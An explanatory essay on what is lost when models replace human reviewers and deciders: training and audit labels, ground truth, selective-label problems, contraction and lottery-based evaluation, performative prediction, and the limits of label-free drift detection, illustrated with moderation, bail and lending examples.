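# When automation removes the people who supplied labels and ground truth

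## What did the human workers supply besides decisions?

Most AI systems that judge posts, loan applications, job candidates or medical scans are built with supervised learning, in which engineers collect past cases with their answers and fit a model that gives similar answers to new cases. The answer attached to a case is its label, and the labels that a developer treats as correct for a given purpose, whatever their source, are the ground truth. Staff who did the work by hand produced many of these labels as a side effect of their jobs. For example, a moderator who deletes a post or a radiologist who reports a tumour creates a labelled case. When a model takes over, this supply shrinks or stops, and anyone who wants to retrain the model, detect a decline in its performance or compare it with a person has to find labels elsewhere. How much that matters depends on what the workers were supplying.

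### One decision and its later uses

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it sixteen months later. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta, traces the removal to a human reviewer's mistake. The reviewer had wrongly added the image to a "bank" for criminal organisations, a store of digital fingerprints of forbidden images, and software then deleted the posts that matched. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to such a bank, so if staff followed the rule, two people made the same mistake.

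Users appealed 215 of the removals, and the reviewers who handled the appeals sided with the user in 210 of them. Those reversals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers. The image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

The reviewer's original judgement became a stored label that software applied to every copy of the image. It could also serve as a training example, since reviewers train Meta's technology whenever they decide a case, according to the company's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). The 210 reversals, also decided by people, were labels too. They were the first evidence that the stored label was wrong, but nobody acted on them. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023) describes a "circuit breaker" that suspends a banked item after a small number of successful appeals. The company expected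 more of its teams to adopt this mechanism, which works only as long as people decide appeals.

### Four by-products

Training labels are the most familiar by-product of human review. Besides deciding whether a post stays up, Meta's reviewers mark which policy it broke, which gives a model more detail to learn from. At TikTok, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, trained models on between 1 and 5 million human-labelled videos for each type of violation. When they cut the training data for sexually suggestive videos to a fifth, the share of violations the model found fell from 63.0% to 55.2%, measured at the setting where half of its flags were right. That share was still rising with more data when they reached the full amount. But Meta (2024) concedes that many earlier review decisions did little to improve its technology, because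 reviewers spent too much of their time on minor or plainly harmless posts that users had reported.

When people review decided cases again, they produce audit labels, which reveal errors. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company samples posts it has acted on and asks people to label them afresh, sometimes using two people and a third to break ties. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation study of moderation queues, describes doing something similar cheaply by adding a sample of the posts a classifier has flagged to reviewers' existing queues. The reviewers already know the current rules and are already paid. By 2020, producing these labels was changing from a by-product of reviewers' work into the work itself. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced that automated systems would review more content first, while staff would spend more time on appeals and on training and measuring the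 automation.

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn at random, with known probability, from a live system and checked afterwards. A gold set is a small collection of cases that experts have labelled with special care, used to score other labellers, human or machine. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) combines the two by having a language model label a daily random sample of what users viewed and validating that model against a gold set.

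An invented example shows what can be calculated from audit labels. A model made a decision on each of 1,000 posts, and careful reviewers then labelled all of them.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes the post | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Model leaves it up | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all cases that truly belong to the category, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. (Platforms often count views instead of posts, since a violation that nobody sees does little harm.) Recall is the share of true cases that the model catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of the other cases that it wrongly flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of removals that were right. Even with a low false positive rate, 19 of the 59 removals were mistakes, so precision is only 68%. Overall accuracy is of little use when violations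 are rare, because a model that removed nothing would be right 95% of the time.

The model's own output fills the rows of this table, but the columns need another source. Suppose the policy team now widens the rule, and 20 of the posts left up become violations. Neither the model nor the posts have changed, but recall drops from 80% to 57% because the model now catches 40 of 70 violations. This is concept drift, a change in the right answer for a given input rather than a change in the inputs. It is routine in moderation. TikTok often revises its labelling guidelines monthly, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* warns that the reported share of views going to violating videos will rise if the guidelines come to cover a new type of content. The table will still show 80% recall until someone who knows the new rule reviews those 20 posts.

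Workers also differ from one another, and researchers can use those differences to measure the effects of decisions. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain in *Leniency Designs* that doctors, bail judges, loan officers and patent examiners agree on many cases but split on the close calls, where some are systematically more lenient. Cases are often assigned more or less by chance. To illustrate their method with made-up figures, suppose a coin flip sends each start-up's patent application either to an examiner who grants 70% or to one who grants 50%. The two groups of firms are alike on average, so any later difference between them must come from the extra grants. If firms with the lenient examiner go on to file 2.3 further applications on average and firms with the strict one file 2.1, then a grant causes (2.3 − 2.1) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 1 further application. A plain comparison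 of successful with refused firms would be misleading, because stronger firms win more patents in the first place. The method assumes that examiners affect firms only through the grant and not, say, by giving advice.

If one model with one fixed threshold replaces both examiners, the denominator is zero. In moderation, the differences between people have a simpler use. For subjective categories, TikTok has two annotators label each video independently, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and colleagues considered using models in more of these roles but decided against it, because a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first.

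The remaining by-product is the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task without the AI's help. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. At TikTok, human annotation of sexually suggestive videos had an F1 score of 0.730 (F1 combines recall and precision, and 1 is perfect). Chen and colleagues needed this baseline to work out that they could hand 38.2% of the videos to a model before the combined quality fell below that of human annotation alone.

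### Judgement labels and outcome labels

Labels differ in what could show them to be wrong. A judgement label is a person's decision, such as "this post breaks the rule", while an outcome label records a later event, such as a default or a cancer diagnosis.

Labels in credit are mostly outcomes. A lender has to choose how many missed payments count as a default, but after that its repayment records show which loans defaulted. It can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a gap known as selective labels. Labels in moderation are mostly judgements. Hiring and medicine have both kinds. A recruiter's shortlist is a judgement, while whether the new employee is still there after a year is an outcome. A manager's performance rating is also a judgement, though it can look like an outcome. A radiologist's reading of a scan is a judgement that a biopsy or the course of the disease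 may later confirm or refute.

Some scholars would put little weight on this distinction. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction, including those that rest on instruments. In one of their examples, a model classified the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When the investigators merged the types into 5 and trained a new model on the same pixels, it reached 92%. The right ground truth depends on what a mission planner needs. In another example, the compiler of a popular test dataset of mushrooms counted species of unknown edibility as poisonous, and researchers have treated the two resulting classes as fact ever since. Experts are not neutral sensors either, since radiologists disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*,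 add that experts and developers define the categories and pass them down to annotation workers, who seldom get a chance to challenge them.

This account of how datasets come about is persuasive, but the two kinds of label still differ. Somebody chose to file the doubtful mushrooms under "poisonous", but that choice doesn't make them poisonous, and a person who eats one may find out that the field guide was wrong. No later event of that sort can overturn a careful finding that a video is clickbait, because what makes the video clickbait is the judgement of people with the authority to interpret the rule.

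Losing workers therefore does more harm when the labels depend on human judgement. A lender that dismisses its loan officers can still see whether borrowers repay or default, so it keeps getting labels for the loans its model approves. But if a platform dismisses all its reviewers, no later event will establish that a post was hate speech. Users will still complain and appeal, but someone has to judge whether they are right. If the platform treats the model's own decisions as the ground truth, the measured error will be zero even when the model is wrong.

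A serious objection is that the written policy determines the correct label, and reviewers only applied it, often while tired, so anything that applies it better can replace them. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, points out that platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion and write their policies as black-and-white rules so that two reviewers will reach the same answer.

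That seems right for easy cases, but it works less well for hard ones. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from Facebook: a bloodied body may belong to a birth scene, a 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl in wartime Vietnam won a Pulitzer Prize, and a community may adopt a slur against itself with good intent. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty when their model poorly applied a 26-word definition of one kind of revealing clothing. The expanded definition came to nearly 1,000 words, and somebody had to look at hard cases to write it. So a platform can probably do without people for most routine readings of its policy, but it still needs them to settle what the policy means in cases its drafters did not foresee.

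### Was the human record worth keeping?

People who favor automation point first to the poor quality of human labels. Chen and colleagues describe manual labeling as inaccurate, inconsistent and slow, costing tens of millions of dollars a month, and annotators need retraining after every guideline change before they can produce new labels. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) treats the subjectivity of the auditors who check human reviews as a separate risk. In Meta's early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The work can also harm the people who do it. Smart and colleagues describe poverty wages, tight surveillance and possible psychological damage, and at TikTok automation has reduced annotators' exposure to distressing material. If a model can produce better labels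 and spare people these harms, there needs to be a good reason to keep people doing the work.

Defenders of human review argue that people err independently. Suppose three reviewers do, and each is right 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If three copies of a model always agree and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. Real reviewers are not fully independent because they share training and guidelines, and the two-reviewer rule did not keep the Colombian cartoon out of the bank. Even if the reviewers were independent, a single model that is right 90% of the time would be slightly more accurate than the panel.

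But that 90% has to be measured against labels from outside the model, and ordinary reviewers' labels may not be good enough. Högberg and colleagues note the puzzle of using human labels to evaluate a system that is supposed to surpass humans. When the model is right and the reviewer is wrong, the score counts an error against the model. Poor human labels are therefore a strong reason not to employ people to decide every case, but only a weak reason not to employ them to check the model. If anything, checking requires better labels than the old workforce produced, from more expert and more expensive people. TikTok's system still relies on such people. Experts choose the precedents that its model consults, and quality-assurance staff sample automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones.

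## What can no longer be measured once a model decides every case?

A lender that replaces its loan officers with a model still receives outcome labels, but only for the loans that the model approves. Human decisions leave the same gap, so the problem of selective labels is older than automation. But automation removes the disagreement between human deciders, which researchers had used to compensate for the missing labels.

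### Outcomes that a decision hides

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm with judges. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, the court's records don't show whether release would have been a mistake. Dropping these cases doesn't fix the comparison, because judges presumably released the people who looked safest, so the remaining cases are not a random sample.

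Medical statisticians call a closely related problem verification bias. It arises when only some patients, not chosen at random, receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

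Missing labels are less of a problem when the label is a reviewer's judgement rather than an outcome. A platform that kept copies of deleted posts can pay reviewers to decide whether each deletion was right. A lender can't fill its gaps this way, because a loan that was never made has no repayment record.

### How much the missing outcomes matter

Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of those, or 35 people, default. The lender can't tell from these records what the default rate would have been if it had approved everyone. The rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, to 33.5%, if all of them would have defaulted. This range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of applicants were refused, so a lender with a million applicants and the same refusal rate would face an equally wide range.

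Only assumptions or new kinds of data can narrow it.

| Assumption about the 300 refused applicants | Default rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% to 33.5% |
| On average at least as risky as approved applicants | 5% to 33.5% |
| At least as risky, and at most four times as risky | 5% to 9.5% |
| As risky as approved applicants with the same type of income | 5.8% |

The second row assumes that the model ranks people correctly on average, which is part of what an evaluation should test. The third row depends on the number four, but nothing in the records of approved borrowers supports four over eight, which would raise the upper end to 15.5%.

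To calculate the single figure in the last row, suppose that 600 applicants have a steady income and 400 an irregular one. The model approved 500 of the first group, of whom 15 (3%) defaulted, and 200 of the second, of whom 20 (10%) defaulted. Applying 3% to all 600 and 10% to all 400 gives 18 + 40 = 58 defaults, or 5.8% of the 1,000 applicants. This assumes that, among people with the same recorded attributes, whether the outcome is visible carries no further information about it. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It is hard to believe here because the model used some other information to decide whom to approve within each income group, and a lender who accepts the 5.8% has to assume that this information was useless for predicting default. Lenders' methods for filling in the missing outcomes, known as reject inference, all require some assumption of this kind.

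Some conclusions are still possible when the default rate is known only within a wide range. If a stricter version of the same model refuses the same 300 people and 40 more, of whom 25 defaulted and 15 repaid, it avoids 25 bad loans and loses 15 good ones. This holds whatever the original 300 would have done, because both versions treat them alike. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a different algorithm could be more accurate for each of two groups of people without being less fair. For one common pair of measures (the error rate, and the gap between the groups' approval rates), they can sometimes construct an alternative that is better under every possible set of missing labels. They have not yet published applications to real decisions. They also warn that accuracy figures based only on visible outcomes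 may overstate performance, which matters because the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems.

### Contraction: borrowing labels from a lenient judge

The stricter loan model was easy to score because every applicant it approved already had a known outcome. A looser model would approve people whose outcomes nobody has seen. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses this asymmetry by starting from the most lenient decision-maker available and working towards stricter ones.

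In an invented example, two judges in one courthouse each receive 1,000 defendants by rota, so their caseloads are alike on average. Judge A releases 900, and 90 of them miss their court date. Judge B releases 700, and 56 miss theirs. To compare a model with Judge B, an analyst starts with the 900 people Judge A released, because all of their outcomes are on record. The model ranks them by predicted risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest 200 as though the model had jailed them, which leaves 700, the number Judge B released. If 42 of these 700 missed their court date, the model's choices would have led to 42 missed dates, compared with Judge B's 56, at the same release rate and with a similar mix of defendants.

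Because the analyst never had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, the method still works when judges act on things the file leaves out, such as a defendant's manner in court. But the 100 people whom Judge A jailed stay in jail throughout the calculation, so the 42 failures result from the decisions of Judge A and the model combined. A model working alone might have released some of those 100 and jailed others instead.

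Contraction fails if the judges are equally strict. If Judge A had also released 700 defendants, the model would have no extra 200 to refuse, and the analyst could learn nothing about how it would choose at that release rate. Contraction also fails if the caseloads differ. If Judge A sat in a court for minor offences, the lower number of failures might have nothing to do with the model. Whatever determines which judge gets a case must be unrelated to the defendant's risk, though it need not be a lottery.

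Random assignment also narrows the range of possible failure rates for the whole population. If a court released everyone, Judge B's records alone would allow a failure rate anywhere from 5.6% to 35.6%, while Judge A's would allow 9% to 19%. The two caseloads come from the same population, so the narrower range holds for both. An analyst willing to assume more can extrapolate from the failure rates among people released, which were 8% for Judge B and 10% for Judge A. A straight line through these points reaches 11% for a judge who released everyone. More judges would add points to the line, but none beyond the release rate of the most lenient judge.

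Two papers from 2025 build on these differences between deciders. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes, and the correction made its algorithms' predictions of misconduct more accurate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when several deciders with different rules are enough to determine a classifier's error exactly, and how tightly the data can bound the error when they aren't.

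### One model, one threshold

Now suppose the court replaces both judges with the model, which releases 700 of every 1,000 defendants. Without the lenient judge, the court no longer sees outcomes for the 200 people she would have released but a stricter rule would have jailed. It can still test a stricter model than the current one. But if the model is wrong to jail a certain kind of defendant, the court will never discover the mistake from new records, because the model jails all defendants of that kind.

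The court has lost overlap, the condition that similar cases sometimes go one way and sometimes the other. Human deciders don't guarantee overlap either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections for selection fail where experts agree so consistently that some cases have almost no chance of receiving a label. A single model with a fixed threshold eliminates overlap for every case.

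In one respect, a model's decisions are easier to analyse than a judge's. A judge may act on unrecorded impressions, so two defendants with identical files may differ in ways that explain both the decision and the outcome. A model has only the file. Narita and Yata (2021) stress in *Algorithm is Experiment* that an algorithm's decisions are unrelated to anything unobserved once the analyst accounts for its inputs. The "missing at random" assumption, which was doubtful when the analyst knew only the type of income, becomes true when the analyst knows every input. But if the model is deterministic, no approved applicant has the same inputs as a refused one, so the analyst has no comparable cases. Human deciders did leave comparable cases, though the reasons for their decisions were uncertain.

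The average effect of the algorithm's recommendation can still be measured near the threshold, and Narita and Yata define a quantity that shows where. It is the average probability of a "yes" within a small ball around a case, in the space of the algorithm's inputs, as the ball shrinks to nothing. For a deterministic rule this quantity is 0 or 1 almost everywhere, but on a smooth boundary between "yes" and "no" it is one half. They prove that the data determine the average effect at points where the quantity lies strictly between 0 and 1, provided that average outcomes change smoothly across the boundary. In regions where it equals 0 or 1, the effect cannot be estimated without further assumptions.

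Narita and Yata's study of a 2020 American relief programme for hospitals shows how much a threshold comparison can change a conclusion. The programme used a fixed rule to decide which hospitals were eligible for money. A plain regression suggested that each additional million dollars let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When Narita and Yata compared hospitals near the eligibility threshold, the apparent benefit vanished, and their estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per million dollars.

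Hospitals report patient numbers whether or not they receive money, but a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approves. The lender can still estimate what would have happened just below its cut-off if it assumes that default rates change smoothly with credit score. If the cut-off is 600 and 12% of borrowers just above it default, then about 12% of the applicants just below it would probably have defaulted too. The lender can use this estimate to decide whether to move the cut-off a little. The estimate doesn't apply to applicants who scored 450, so it can't reveal whether they include a group of reliable borrowers whom the model consistently misjudges.

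### Buying overlap back with a lottery

A lender can restore overlap by approving a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves 30 of the 300 refused applicants by lottery, and 6 of them default. Each refused applicant had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so those 6 defaults represent an estimated 60 among the 300. Adding the 35 defaults among the 700 ordinary approvals gives 95 in 1,000, an estimated default rate of 9.5%.

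This is inverse probability weighting, in which an analyst divides each observed outcome by the probability of observing it. With *n* applicants, where *Y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment and *e* is the applicant's chance of approval, the estimate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *Y*/*e* over everyone approved = (35/1 + 6/0.1)/1,000 = 9.5%.

Unlike the assumptions in the table, the lottery requires no opinion about how risky the refused applicants are. However, its estimate is noisy. One more default among the 30 would raise it by a percentage point, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%. The number of cases to include in such a check depends on cost as well as statistics.

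The lottery need not give everyone the same chance. A lender might approve 20% of the applicants who narrowly missed the threshold and 2% of those who look worst. This would save money, but each person approved from the worst group would then represent 50 applicants, so a single default could greatly change the result. If a group has no chance of approval, weighting cannot make up for the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues therefore require strict overlap, meaning that the probability of seeing an outcome stays above a fixed minimum for every kind of case. A manager's hand-picked exceptions cannot replace the lottery, because the manager may choose people for reasons that also predict repayment.

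Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, treats these approvals as an investment. When the decision-maker ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is to start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as labels accumulate, because each label is most useful early on. If conditions then change, the lender will have stopped making these approvals just when it needs new labels. A lender that expects concept drift therefore has a reason to run a small lottery permanently.

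There are also decisions nobody would randomize to obtain labels, such as whether to continue or withdraw life support. For predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the patients whose recovery nobody could observe. This method replaces missing outcome labels with judgement labels, so it needs experts who can still supply them.

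### When the prediction changes the outcome

A lender's decision can change an applicant's outcome as well as determine whether the lender sees it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower then defaults, the bank records a correct forecast. The paper calls predictions performative when acting on them influences what they predict. In medicine, a poor prognosis can lead doctors to stop treatment, and the patient then dies.

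The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the effect of retraining, and their formulas also fit a hypothetical lender with two groups of borrowers. Before any model existed, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group defaulted. The model forecasts default rates of 50% plus *θ* for the high-risk group and 50% minus *θ* for the low-risk group. The resulting interest rates push outcomes towards the forecasts, so the groups default at 50% plus and minus (*μ* + *εθ*), respectively, where *μ* = 0.2 is the original difference from 50% and *ε* = 0.2 is the strength of the model's influence.

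The first model, trained on the old data, forecasts that 70% of the high-risk group will default. Once the model sets interest rates, 74% default. The lender retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual default rate both settle at 75%.

| Model | Forecast for high-risk group | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
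| First model, *θ* = *μ* | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model, *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model, *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is judged on the outcomes it produces. The optimal model in the table has a lower error than the stable one because its exaggerated 83% forecast drives more of the high-risk group into default, which makes the group easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to predictive error, and this model is the worst of the three for high-risk borrowers.

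A stable model can be much further from optimal than this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model may be the one with the highest error. Suppose both of the lender's groups start with a 50% default rate and *ε* is raised to 0.8. If an early model forecasts 60% for one group and 40% for the other, the actual rates will be 58% and 42%, and repeated retraining will move the forecasts closer to 50% until they are 50% for everyone. Half of each group then defaults. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 50% chance happen half the time, but they don't distinguish the people who will default from those who won't, and the squared error is 0.25. If the lender had forecast 100% and 0%, the groups would have defaulted at 90% and 10%, and the error would have been 0.10. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025)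 shows that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests across subgroups while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

But no decent lender would want the model with an error of 0.10, which ruins one of two groups that began with identical prospects. Accuracy is a poor goal when a model can make its own forecasts come true. Perdomo notes that developers can instead score a model on the outcomes it brings about, such as how few people default. To do so, they need to know how outcomes respond to different models, which they can't learn from the records of a single model. Retraining doesn't require this knowledge, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this as one reason researchers often settle for stability, which is also easier to verify.

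Some theory is more encouraging about retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Watch time then depends on both the video's quality and the prediction. If the prediction counts for twice as much as quality, plain retraining inflates the predictions without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty of 3 in his formula, the predictions converge to half the quality score, so they are too low but rank the videos correctly. He also shows that three successive models are enough to calculate how strongly predictions influence outcomes, if nothing else changes.

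However, Hardt assumes that the platform never stops collecting data on any kind of video, even if it shows some kinds very rarely. A video that nobody sees has no watch time. His reassurance about performative labels therefore doesn't hold when labels are selective, as when a lender's model refuses every applicant of a certain kind.

Fixed thresholds can also prevent retraining from settling on a stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In an extreme version, every student who gets help graduates and every student who doesn't get it fails. If the model predicts failure, the school helps everyone and they all graduate. A model retrained on those results predicts success, so the school withdraws the help and everyone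 fails. Retraining on the latest results therefore alternates between the two predictions forever. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among a series of models can restore stability, however outcomes respond to predictions. Where the models disagree, this would also treat similar cases differently, restoring some overlap between cases that get help and cases that don't. Stability does not guarantee that a mixture of models, or a single model, is a good one.

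In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A lender can still learn something from a hold-out group, a random set of cases that the model doesn't decide and whose outcomes the lender tracks. In the example with the table, the stable model looks faultless in the lender's records because it forecasts that 75% of the high-risk group will default, and 75% do. If the lender charged a random sample of that group a standard interest rate regardless of the model's prediction, about 70% of the sample would default. The difference of five percentage points is the effect of the model's predictions, which retraining would never have revealed.

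## Can drift be detected without new human labels?

Hold-out groups and reviewers cost money, whereas recording a deployed model's inputs and outputs costs almost nothing, so engineers tend to watch those records for signs of decline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, although the statistics on engineers' dashboards correlate only weakly with real losses of performance. Whether such monitoring can work depends on what has changed.

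### Three kinds of change

Let *X* be an input, such as a post or a loan file, and *Y* its correct label. The probability of meeting a particular input with a particular label can be split in two ways:

P(*X* and *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* given *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* given *Y*)

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*X*) | P(*Y* given *X*) | A lender attracts more young applicants, who repay as often as earlier applicants with the same files |
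| Label shift | P(*Y*) | P(*X* given *Y*) | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept drift | P(*Y* given *X*) | P(*X*), in the pure case | A platform widens a rule, and some posts that used to comply now break it |

The categories overlap when inputs are ambiguous. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence in an epidemic. Suppose half of patients with pneumonia cough, and 5% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has a 1% chance of having it. In an outbreak that affects 5% of patients, the chance is 34%. The outbreak changes the right conclusion to draw from a cough, but it also changes the inputs, because the share of patients who cough rises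 from 5% to 7%.

Pure concept drift cannot be detected without labels. Any monitor that works without labels relies on quantities calculated from the inputs, such as the model's score, its confidence, its flags and its disagreements with a second model. If P(*X*) stays the same, the distributions of all these quantities stay the same too, however the correct labels change. This is why the model's flags did not reveal the widened rule in the earlier moderation example.

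Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this case on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. The test changed the labels but not the applicants' data, and tracked four common monitoring statistics. None of them changed in any period. This was guaranteed because the statistics don't use labels, so the test is better read as a check on the software than as a discovery. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that an analyst could know the new distribution of inputs almost perfectly and still not know which labels go with which inputs.

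In practice, the blind spot is often smaller than this suggests. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), label-free detectors assume that inputs and correct answers tend to change together. They often do. A new kind of scam usually brings unfamiliar payment patterns, and new slang brings new words. A platform that rewrites its own rule also knows when the rule changed, though not necessarily how the change affected accuracy. Gradual changes in what familiar inputs mean are harder to detect. If rents rise, for example, borrowers may default more often than earlier borrowers with identical files.

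Drift tests can also raise false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a change in the data was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to the business. With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to affect anyone. The choice of detector also matters. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) examined ten detectors and dropped three because they were too slow or depended on chance. It tested the other seven on eleven real data streams and recommended three, depending on which measure of success the user cares about.

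### One flagged share, two explanations

Even when the outputs do change, the change can have more than one cause. On a platform where 10% of posts break the rules, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of posts. If the flagged share rises to 22%, prevalence may have doubled to 20%, since 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. Or prevalence may still be 10% and the false positive rate may have risen to 14.4%, since 0.90 × 10% + 0.144 × 90% is also about 22%.

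| Per 1,000 posts | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 135 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Prevalence doubles | 220 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| False positive rate rises to 14.4% | 220 | 90 | 130 | 41% |

The flagged share is 22% whether prevalence has doubled or the false positive rate has risen. If prevalence has doubled, the classifier's flags are more reliable than before and the platform has a growing problem with its users, but if the false positive rate has risen, most flags are wrong and the problem is the classifier.

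A false positive rate can rise this much without any change to the model or the rule. Suppose the classifier looks for violent content and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary posts and 32% of news reports about violence. If news reports make up a tenth of the innocent posts, the overall false positive rate is 5%. If a war breaks out and their share rises to just over 41%, the overall rate rises to 14.4%. An engineer could see that posts about the war had increased, but would need labels to find out how many of them broke the rules.

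If the engineer is willing to assume that recall and the false positive rate have not changed, the flagged share does reveal the prevalence. Flags come from true cases that the model catches and other cases that it wrongly flags, so

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

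With the figures above, this is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) discusses it for AI judges, which are models that label cases in place of people. Pinterest uses it when measuring prevalence.

The formula has no solution if recall equals the false positive rate, because the model then flags true cases and other cases equally often. It can also give impossible answers, such as an estimated prevalence of −2.4% if the flagged share fell to 3%. Such a result is a useful warning that at least one of the two assumed rates is wrong, unless the sample was small enough for chance to explain it. However, most changes in the rates produce a plausible number and no warning.

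The correction also needs some initial labels to measure the two rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on a few of them. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had checked a rapid test of this kind against a laboratory test on 221 people with HIV and 32 without, and found a recall of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with an even larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the 32 people without HIV, only one of whom had tested positive.

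Lipton and colleagues extend the idea to any number of categories. From the model's past results, they build a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true category. Multiplying this matrix by the unknown frequencies of the categories must give the frequencies of the model's predictions, which can be counted without labels. With two categories, solving these equations gives the Rogan–Gladen formula. In one of their examples, a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia starts to flag 5% of patients in January. If its recall was 60% and its false positive rate 0.04% (invented figures), the true prevalence is (0.05 − 0.0004) / (0.60 − 0.0004), or about 8.3%. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), later methods that repeatedly update the estimated frequencies from the model's probabilities are more accurate, but they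 make the same assumption.

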